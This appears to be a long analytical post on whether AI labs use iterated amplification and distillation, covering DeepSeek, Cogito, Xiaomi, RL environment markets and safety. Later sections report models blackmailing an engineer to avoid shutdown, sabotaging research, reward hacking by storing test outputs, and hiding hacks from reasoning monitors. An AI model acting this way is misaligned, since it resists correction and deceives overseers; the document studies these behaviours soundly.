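*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The vote amplifies the model further without needing a checker. According to Nature Asia, in the version of the DeepSeek work that Nature published later in 2025, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the mathematics test and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

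R1-Zero was hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek didn't stop there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, sets out the next stages:

1. DeepSeek collected reasoning from R1-Zero, filtered it heavily, and used it to fine-tune the original pre-trained model.
2. It trained the result with reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the gains levelled off.
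3. It had this model produce many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly a quarter were general queries.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with scores for general helpfulness.

The first stage is what Gwern supposed OpenAI had done with o1. A model learned to reason by trial and error, and its successor trained on cleaned-up records of that reasoning. The third stage repeats this process. DeepSeek therefore documented at least two rounds of the loop within one project, although people designed every stage and decided when to move to the next.

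DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. To test whether the small models needed R1, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), that model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's output scored 72.6%.

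This is strong evidence that distillation works. A small model learned far more from reasoning that R1 had found with a lot of compute than from its own trial and error. But these models are smaller than their teacher and were meant to be cheaper, so they don't continue the loop, which requires a lab to train a model that ends up stronger than its teacher.

### When the same model is teacher and student

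One reward for a whole solution gives a model very little information. A solution can be thousands of tokens long with one bad step near the middle, and the checker reports only that the final answer is wrong. On-policy self-distillation, which several teams proposed in 2026, gives the model feedback on every token.

The teacher and the student are the same network with different information. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also sees something extra, usually a correct solution. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) stresses that the teacher doesn't write a solution of its own. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

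*VASPO* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = average of (1/T) Σₜ D( π_θ̄(· | hₜ, z) ‖ π_θ(· | hₜ) )

The average runs over problems x, each with its extra information z, and over the student's attempts at them. T is the number of tokens in an attempt, and hₜ is the problem followed by the attempt up to token t. D measures how different two distributions are. The first is the teacher's, which is conditioned on z, and the second is the student's, which isn't. The bar on θ̄ means that training treats the teacher's parameters as fixed and updates only the student's.

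Suppose the student assigns a 50% probability each to adding and subtracting at some step. The teacher, which has seen the solution, assigns 90% to adding. If D is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, this step contributes about 0.37 to the loss before averaging. Once the student assigns 80% to adding, this falls to about 0.04. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas RLVR would give it one number at the end.

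The versions differ in whether the teacher can improve during training, which matters for the comparison with IDA. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so there is only one round of distillation. A teacher that shares the student's current parameters can improve as the student does. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that such a teacher does improve during training, which makes the process a loop.

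The source of the extra information also matters. If people wrote the solutions, the model is learning from people, but efficiently. Penaloza and colleagues took their information from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They recorded it dealing with simulated shop customers and planning trips, and showed their teacher only its actions, since many companies hide their models' reasoning. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), the teacher can see error messages and failed tests from the student's own code, or one of the student's successful attempts.

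Tan and Hong's version is the closest to a self-contained loop. Their model tries each problem several times, and a checker marks the answers. The teacher sees the shortest correct attempt and uses it to correct the early part of the longest wrong one. This requires a way to check the final answer but no outside solution. The correction counts most when about half the attempts succeed, and not at all when they all fail.

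The two researchers tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using three sets of competition problems. The method beat GRPO alone in all nine combinations of model and problem set. The largest model averaged 65.6%, 1.6 points better than with GRPO alone and 0.8 points better than with reference solutions. For the two smaller models, reference solutions worked better overall. This may be because a model has to be fairly good before its own successes are useful for teaching it, but a 0.8-point difference on one model is weak evidence for that.

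In π-Distill, the main method proposed by Penaloza and colleagues, the teacher attempts tasks with the extra information and gets better at using it, while the student learns to do the same tasks without it. They explicitly compare this to expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that here alternates between improving the teacher and distilling it into the student. Self-distillation can also make a model worse at reasoning, which *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) investigates.

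### What the developers report

Deep Cogito says outright that it uses IDA. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that a small team had built from Llama and Qwen models in about 75 days. To amplify a model, the company uses techniques such as written reasoning, answer verification and sampling several responses. It argues that a model copying a larger one can't surpass the larger model, and that IDA removes this limit.

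A few months later, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) added larger models and more detail. The company trained three of the four new models mainly to answer better without visible reasoning, by distilling what they could do with it, which is very close to Ord's sketch. It also rewarded the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, for a good thinking process as well as a good final answer. That model matched the latest version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. The company puts the cost of all eight Cogito models at under $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand training experiments.

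Successful distillation should produce shorter reasoning for the same results. But the announcements don't give the number of rounds or compare one round with the next. Deep Cogito also says it uses the method in every domain, including those without checkable answers, but it doesn't explain how it tells good answers from bad ones there. The models started from other companies' work, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' ability came from the loop.

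DeepSeek doesn't use Christiano's term, but its reports are more detailed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for different domains and amounts of reasoning. The lab fine-tuned each specialist, then trained it through reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the specialists on attempts that the single model had generated. This on-policy distillation replaced a stage DeepSeek had used previously, in which one model learned everything through mixed reinforcement learning.

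A program could not check the answers to some of those tasks. For these, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides, and the model learning the tasks also graded the attempts. Reinforcement learning improved both its answers and its grading, with only a small set of human judgements to guide it. *AI 2027* has models become good enough at judging subjective work to train on it in 2027. DeepSeek described its arrangement in mid-2026 and calls the scoring highly robust. But a model grading its own work may well miss the same errors it made when answering, so its grades are weaker evidence than a passed test or a checked proof.

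Xiaomi, the phone maker, also merges specialists in this way, and its researchers have tried repeating the process. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering from the same 30-billion-parameter starting model, then distilled them into one model. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, the combined model scored 0.937. They used it to train new specialists in mathematics and following instructions, which raised the score to 1.030, and distilled again. The second combined model scored 0.986, better than the first but still slightly below the original specialists.

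Here a lab clearly ran the loop, measured the results and repeated it, though only once. The researchers found that the specialists need to come from the same model as the student. When they replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5% to 45.6%. With another version of the loss, it fell to under 1%. A teacher built from the same model as the student tends to suggest steps the student might have taken anyway, which makes it easier to follow. This gives labs a practical reason to build teachers from their own models.

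Developers also use the method beyond test models. Ma and colleagues used it for the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, and the combined model matched or beat the specialists on five of seven benchmarks. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi combines the specialists' feedback with rewards for correct results by default. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models whose developers distil from several specialists.

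News reports often use "distillation" to mean training on the output of a competitor's model. This can help a lab catch up, but it isn't IDA, because the lab hasn't amplified its own model. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks Chinese labs do this mainly early in post-training, to get a model started in a new domain. He expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final performance.

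Producing training material may now be harder than designing the algorithm. DeepSeek trained its next release with a standard recipe of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the gains to better training material. The lab built automated systems that produce tasks together with solutions and ways to check them, and simulated environments where agents can practise cheaply. Christiano's experiments used a ready-made collection of questions, whereas producing that collection is now most of the work for DeepSeek.

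OpenAI has been open about amplification. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher, explains that longer thinking helps but eventually takes too long, so his team also has many agents work in parallel. This is less efficient, because no single agent has all the information, but much faster. The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Patel calculates that one person thinking full-time would take about 4,000 years to use that many tokens.

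Patel also suggests that a model with a lot of inference compute previews what ordinary models will do a few years later. IDA would produce this pattern, since each model would learn to do with little compute what its predecessor did with a lot, but so would any other source of steady improvement. Brown's account of the agents is first-hand evidence that OpenAI amplifies its models on an enormous scale. It doesn't establish that OpenAI trains their successors on the results, which was the other half of Gwern's claim.

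The table shows how each method fits the pattern, and whether there is a published account of it or only an inference or forecast.

| Method | Amplifier | Distiller | Checker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **STaR** | Written reasoning, with the answer as a hint after a failure | Fine-tuning on reasoning that reached the right answer | Known answers | Published experiment |
| **R1-Zero** | Many attempts at each problem | GRPO | Rules that compare answers or run code | Documented by DeepSeek |
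| **R1's smaller models** | R1's long reasoning | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Selection of R1's answers | Documented, but doesn't continue the loop |
| **Self-distillation with a reference solution** | The same model with the solution in view | Matching the teacher's next-token probabilities | None in the basic loss, since the solution is supplied | Published experiments |
| **Self-distillation in Tan and Hong** | Several attempts, with a correct one shown to the teacher | GRPO and matching the teacher | Automatic check of the final answer | Published experiments on small models |
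| **Merging of specialists** | Reinforcement learning in separate domains | On-policy distillation into one model | Answers, tests and, for some tasks, a model's judgement | Documented by DeepSeek and Xiaomi |
| **Cogito** | Longer thinking, several responses, answer verification | Training the result into the model's parameters | Answer verification; unexplained for subjective tasks | The company's own description |
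| **o1 to o3** | Long o1 sessions | Training on cleaned-up solutions | Presumably known answers | Gwern's inference |
| **OpenBrain's models in *AI 2027*** | Longer thinking, tools and other AIs | Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks and the models' own judgement | Forecast for 2027 |

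## The view that labs are doing something else

Almost every method labs have documented relies on a checker. Christiano's scheme has none, so all the improvement has to come from more reasoning.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has followed Christiano's work for years, suspects that the labs went another way because language models don't reason well enough, even after training on nearly everything people have written, for repeated amplification to take them arbitrarily far. AI companies instead rely mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a check from outside the model supplies new information.

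Dai offered this as an impression, asked other readers whether it was wrong, and wondered what the cause might be. Today's models may have a fixable flaw in their design or training. Human reasoning may not amplify very far either, in which case HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting each other, was never going to work. Or perhaps no reasoner can become arbitrarily capable just by repeating the process.

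### More thought or more evidence

One commenter was sure that the models have a fixable flaw, but also described limits that would apply to HCH. Thinking can draw out what the facts you have imply, but it can't supply facts you lack. Measuring something often takes far less effort than deducing it. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, however long the forecaster thinks.

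These limits matter less in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question and an ideal reasoner wouldn't need a checker. Real models need one because they make mistakes that a good checker doesn't share. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If eleven copies vote, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, so training on the vote would make the model worse. A checker that recognises the right answer would find it among the eleven attempts 99.6% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer is already the most common, so it helps on questions that the model usually gets right, as in Christiano's reliability amplification.

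Besides counting votes, H can split the question into parts, which may expose the mistake if the parts are easier than the whole. Dai worries that current models don't gain enough from this kind of help to keep the process going.

Researchers have tried training models on their own majority votes, without giving them any correct answers. On four base models this worked about as well as RLVR, and on synthetic tasks that gradually became harder, the model kept improving. But in long runs the model learned to make its answers agree rather than be correct, and its performance collapsed. Reasoning without a checker can evidently amplify today's models to some extent, but a lab that wants to train for a long time has good reason to use a checker.

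A commenter in Dai's thread made the best case for treating RLVR as a form of IDA. The commenter argued that much of the recent gain in capability comes from models taking a long time to figure something out and then training to figure it out more quickly. This also happens in RLVR, so the two methods differ less than Dai suggested.

Another commenter accepted this but saw a limit. When there are many things to try, a model needs some sense of which are promising before it can find anything worth learning. The web contains plenty of mathematics and code that is easy to check, which may be enough to teach a model this sense across the range of human ability and a little beyond, but might not take it much further.

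A third commenter asked what the practical difference was, since training on successful outputs raises the probability of the tokens in them and RLVR seems to do much the same. The commenter wanted Dai to describe an actual amplification procedure before comparing the results. They also thought that current models lack people's ability to develop intuitions about a question, and about similar ones, by thinking about it for longer, because a model's parameters stay the same however long it writes.

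The replies show that labs do use slow, compute-heavy thinking to train faster models. But RLVR still relies on an outside check to determine which answers are correct, so it is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to Christiano's plan, which is meant for tasks that nobody can score.

### What the labs buy and build

Labs need many tasks that come with a way to check the results, and by early 2026 they were buying them from a growing industry. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. The main product is the training environment, a simulated setting that determines what a model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. Each task combines a prompt with a grader, which can be a program or a model that scores the attempt against a rubric (a written scoring guide).

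| Environment | Example of a task | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| **A software project at one point in its history** | Fix a bug | Runs the project's tests |
| **A copy of Airbnb's website** | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates | Checks the final answer |
| **A copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal** | Work out five-year growth rates for a list of companies | Compares the figures with the correct ones |
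| **A copy of Excel** | Summarise revenue by region in a pivot table | Compares the result with a reference solution |

Mathematics and programming came first, but demand was growing quickly for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, although a complicated software task occasionally cost $20,000. Suppliers charged about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A lab that wanted exclusive use paid four or five times as much.

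Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million, so the $1 billion is best treated as an upper figure Anthropic discussed.

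The work also takes a lot of people. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier reports that experts in its network worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full-time. Suppliers have a reason to advertise large numbers, but this one gives some idea of how much the labs still depend on human labour.

These experts have a different job from H. They write tasks and rubrics that specify what a good result looks like, and the model has to work out how to produce one. Christiano wanted to capture people's judgement about how to reach a good result as well as their judgement about the result itself.

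Other features of this market do resemble IDA. A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Labs might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones, which may by then have become learnable. In 2018, Christiano and his co-authors similarly made the problems larger each time X reached 85% accuracy. Labs also save successful attempts and use them in later fine-tuning, as Gwern supposed OpenAI had done with o1. One founder said that trailing labs tend to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

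The quality of environments varies. One lab researcher complained about buggy copies of websites that suppliers had produced hastily with AI. Some people therefore expect a burst of progress when labs get good environments, but Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a rapid improvement in environment quality is unlikely to push progress above its existing trend.

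Pre-training remains a large expense that amplification doesn't replace. In Dai's thread, a commenter noted that DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, while the web contains perhaps 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text at most, about ten times as much as either lab used. The commenter thought this shortage of text would keep labs from building models larger than about 10 trillion parameters. Text written by models could relax this limit.

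### Is it the dominant plan?

Whether IDA is the labs' dominant plan depends on how we measure dominance and how broadly we define IDA. If IDA requires a person to divide up questions, no leading lab has described training its main models this way. The claim that IDA is dominant is more plausible if any resource-intensive procedure can count as amplification.

One measure is the share of compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, wrote when o3 was new that labs were generally spending little on reinforcement learning. They have since scaled it up, but the leading labs don't publish how they divide their compute. The market for tasks allows a rough estimate. Barber and Denain cite a figure of about $2,400 for the compute that a lab spends on each task during reinforcement learning. If the average task costs $1,000, then each dollar spent on tasks goes with $2.40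 of compute:

compute on bought tasks ≈ spending on tasks × $2,400 / price per task

OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 is about $19 billion, roughly double the figure for 2025. A lab that spent a full $1 billion on tasks would use $2.4 billion of compute on them, about 13% of OpenAI's total. With $150 million, which is closer to Wing VC's estimate, it would use $360 million, or about 2%.

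This calculation combines one company's purchases with another's compute budget, and it omits tasks that labs build themselves or generate automatically, which could be most of them. Labs would need a great many of these omitted tasks for RLVR to be the largest use of their compute, though that is possible. The figures available at the end of 2026 don't show whether it is the largest use, and a confident claim that most compute goes into this loop needs better evidence.

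The claim has more support if we look at the share of gains. Reinforcement learning accounts for R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics, and SemiAnalysis notes that the step from GPT-4o to o1 helped most on tasks with checkable answers. So the loop plausibly accounts for most of the recent improvement in competition mathematics. But we can't neatly separate its contribution from that of pre-training, because the same training might have achieved very little with a weaker pre-trained model.

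According to one analysis of reinforcement learning for language models, most of the benefit comes from models learning to use longer reasoning well, and improvement at a fixed length is too small to drive progress. If so, labs have mostly become better at amplification, and distillation contributes less than Gwern suggests. Deep Cogito's shorter reasoning chains are evidence against this, but they may not be good evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

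The claim is weakest when compared with what the labs say they intend. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and that Anthropic expects systems like Claude to find breakthroughs in 2027 that would otherwise take years. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* describes OpenAI's stated goal as recursive self-improvement through hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. He points out that this means AI doing AI research, not an AI rewriting its own algorithm.

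These plans concern the research loop, though an automated researcher might well improve the training loop or replace it with something better. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, also treat the two separately. In their classification of self-improving AI, they group RLVR and STaR together as training on a model's own output, and list systems that design more capable versions of themselves as a separate, still theoretical category. They think the frontier labs are clearly aiming for self-improving AI.

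IDA in the wide sense is therefore a major part of how labs train models for tasks whose results can be checked. Calling it the dominant plan gives too little weight to pre-training and to what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to build next.

### A trusted person at the root

The difference matters for safety. In Christiano's inductive argument, each trustworthy model helps produce the next. The argument depends on a trusted person at the start, an overseer stronger than the student, and training by imitation instead of by optimizing for reward. A lab could get the capability gains without meeting any of these conditions.

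Labs still base training on people's judgement, but often indirectly. Anthropic gives its models written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and it plays a central part in training. With AI feedback, a model judges or rewrites answers against such principles, so people don't have to assess each one. In the 2018 scheme, H′ likewise stood in for H most of the time, but H continued to answer questions for it to learn from. A model can misunderstand written principles, so somebody has to check that it hasn't.

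The people at the root also had help from models. The constitution lists several Claude models among its authors. Contractors who write training tasks may use language models too, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that preventing this was part of what made quality control hard. Neither practice is necessarily bad, since Christiano also wanted models to help people, but his argument required each helper to be trustworthy already. A chatbot that a contractor uses without disclosing it hasn't passed any test of trustworthiness.

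In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that wasn't good enough. They tried to select good training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning. It worked worse than a general-purpose model with instructions. They attribute this to the preference model being poor at judging proper behaviour in the situations they were studying. Claude had a similar weakness, and feedback from a judge won't correct a weakness that the judge shares.

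### Imitation instead of reward

The same work shows that imitation is still important for safety training. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would stop this and also improve behaviour in other situations. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, which resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in 22% of tests on average.

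They first generated dilemmas like those in the tests and had a model judge throw out every response in which the assistant misbehaved. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced the rate only to 15%. Next, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The best version encouraged responses that discussed the ethics of the situation, and lowered the rate to about 3%. Using this method with 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

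This is amplification and distillation with Anthropic's instructions in place of H. It clearly beat selection, in which the researchers kept the good responses the model was already giving. A response can avoid blackmail without showing why blackmail is wrong, so selecting on the action alone leaves out much of what the researchers wanted the model to learn.

In the most efficient training data, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the user asked for advice. Claude wrote and revised these questions, answered them with extra instructions, then reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended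 on that step.

The advice data also produced the best overall result on an automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. The model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

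In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmful behaviour. This is encouraging for Christiano's hope that a model can acquire good values that later training preserves.

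But the researchers ran only one round of this process, and they don't claim it would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage hacking. Labs train for capability in those environments, so one part of a lab's training may build good behaviour while another part weakens it. Weston and Foerster list reward hacking and drift away from human reasoning among the open problems with training on a model's own output.

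Reward hacking may do harm outside the tasks where a model learns it. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to hack in its production coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the effect outside Anthropic's setup. OpenAI researchers ran some of the same tests on one of their models and found no such misalignment, but that model had rarely managed to hack rewards during training.

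On-policy self-distillation might seem to avoid the problem, because people can read the extra information the teacher receives, whereas RLVR reinforces anything that gets a high score. Some people who work on safety therefore think self-distillation would be a much safer way to train frontier models. Cursor reportedly uses it for its coding models but combines it with RLVR, which would remove much of the supposed safety advantage.

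The objection is that the extra information may itself come from a hack. People can't write hints for every hard task, so a lab would probably let a model try until it succeeded, then extract a hint from the successful attempt. If the model succeeded by hacking, the hint describes how to hack. Given this hint, the teacher assigns a higher probability to the tokens that lead to the hack, and the student learns to do the same. A lab could have another model reject suspicious hints, but it could equally well add a judge to RLVR that penalizes suspicious attempts. Either way, the result depends on whether the judging model notices the hack.

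For example, suppose a programming task has three tests. A program could pass them by storing the three expected outputs, without calculating anything. Such a program would be short, and Tan and Hong's method shows the teacher the shortest attempt that passes. They tested it on competition mathematics, where this trick isn't available, but a lab that applied the same rule to code might choose the program with the stored outputs as its example. Only experiments could show how often this would happen. The argument shows that changing the algorithm can't make up for a grader that accepts bad work, but not that self-distillation is worse than RLVR.

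### An overseer stronger than the student

Christiano's overseer had to understand the model it inspected, whereas a test suite reliably checks the points it covers and nothing else. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In a coding task, for instance, a model may look up the solution or find the real fix in a later version of the project that somebody forgot to hide. Closing such gaps takes many rounds of testing. Models had become less likely to exploit them over the previous year, but preventing reward hacking remained a top priority.

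Model graders can judge things that tests can't, such as whether a program has a sensible design. Weston and Foerster describe them as a standard part of frontier training. But graders are often no stronger than the model they grade, and for DeepSeek-V4 the two were the same model. A rubric or a reference solution gives the grader an advantage over the model it grades, much as H gains an advantage from having several copies of X. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and the model can learn to satisfy it in ways the writer would have rejected.

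An overseer can also read the model's written reasoning. Models often state there that they are about to take a shortcut, which makes hacks much easier to catch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning in one of Google's training runs. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the results aren't about Argon.

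Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also became 26% more common, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

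In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. But this evidence comes from a single accident, which Google analysed afterwards. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

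Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions a framework for working out when a lab can safely train on a model's written reasoning. The risk is greatest when two parts of the reward conflict. If a model earns points for a hack and loses points for mentioning it, it scores highest by hacking silently. A reward for short reasoning can cause a similar conflict. In one experiment, researchers penalised a model for long reasoning while it tracked a series of coin flips, and it resorted to abbreviations that an outside reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

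This is a particular problem for IDA. Christiano's overseer needed some way to see how a model reaches its decisions, and for current models the most convenient way is to read their written reasoning. If a lab distils that reasoning away, so that the model learns to skip it, the lab would have to rely more on testing the model's behaviour or examining the network directly.

Some labs hope that AI can help solve such problems by doing alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI announced plans to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and its goal of autonomous AI researchers by 2028 would presumably include this kind of work. Like Christiano's plan, this one uses today's models to make tomorrow's trustworthy. But Christiano's overseer inspects a slightly weaker model at each step. With automated alignment research, people have to decide without a test suite whether a new safety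 method works, perhaps for models much stronger than any they have tried it on.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue that labs should train models specifically to collaborate with people on research, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. They argue that this would be faster and safer than trying to remove people from the process. It would also leave people better able to understand the methods they are approving. Google reported in October 2026 that AI had not yet significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end, and that people were still involved even where models had automated parts of it.

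## The case that the loop gives gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued for gradual progress from how technology usually develops, without relying on IDA. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody usually builds that version first. An incredibly intelligent AI should therefore follow a slightly less intelligent one. His second, more contentious premise is that the slightly less intelligent AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the smarter one.

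He also argued that the profit motive should make progress gradual. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that merely transforms the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. Growth should therefore pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%, and the strongest systems would arrive in a world that earlier ones had already transformed.

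In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section. He accepted that one can nearly always find a precursor, but denied that the precursor has to matter much. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may not have 95% of the ability, let alone 95% of the effect. For example, no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep early AI from doing much for the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because other steps take most of the time.

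### The missing ingredient

People who expect a jump often think AI lacks some ingredient and will improve suddenly once a lab finds it. The evidence they cite most is that humans can do far more than chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. He argued that the traits it selects for change smoothly, while others can change very fast as a side effect. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so it should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about possible minds, which is that small changes can have enormous effects. A fairly small number of genes, added to an ape that had evolved for ape problems, produced an animal that can build nuclear plants. He argued that AI developers could come across such a change whatever they are aiming for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of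 Christiano's reply, calls the arguments speculative, and its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Christiano also said that inventions that depend on one secret ingredient are historically uncommon, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked for good counterexamples. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

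A more specific candidate for the ingredient is universality, the ability to learn to do almost anything given enough time. Christiano expected that if universality is as valuable as people think, designers would give up speed or low cost to get it as early as possible, so the first universal AIs would be weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but asked what happens when a lab gives the weak universal AI 100 times as much compute. The argument does not imply that the next stage would take years.

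So far language models have followed Christiano's pattern of becoming broad while still weak. They also remain uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. This is decent evidence against the idea that a single ingredient supplies every ability at once, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about what more compute will do.

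Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the mediocre pile also comes before the great one, but perhaps by only an hour. Each neutron in a pile sets off, on average, some number of further neutrons. If that number is 0.999, then 1,000 neutrons fall to about 370 after 1,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and to about 22 million after 10,000.

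Christiano's argument doesn't imply that progress will be slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. Christiano wants labs to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment catch up.

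### Expensive answers as a preview

IDA would give this general argument a definite mechanism, because the slightly worse version of the next model already exists. It is the current model with much more compute per answer. Write Aₙ(c) for what the nth model can do when it spends c on each answer, and suppose that amplification multiplies the spending by k. Distillation then aims for

Aₙ₊₁(c) ≈ Aₙ(k × c)

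and usually falls a little short. For progress to jump, the new model would have to do something at the ordinary price that its predecessor couldn't do at k times the price.

Suppose a model can audit a company's accounts only by using 100 times the usual inference compute, so that an audit costs $500 instead of $5. The lab needs a year to train a model that can do it for $5. Accountants, regulators and rival labs can pay for the $500 version in the meantime, so they have a year's notice before the skill becomes cheap.

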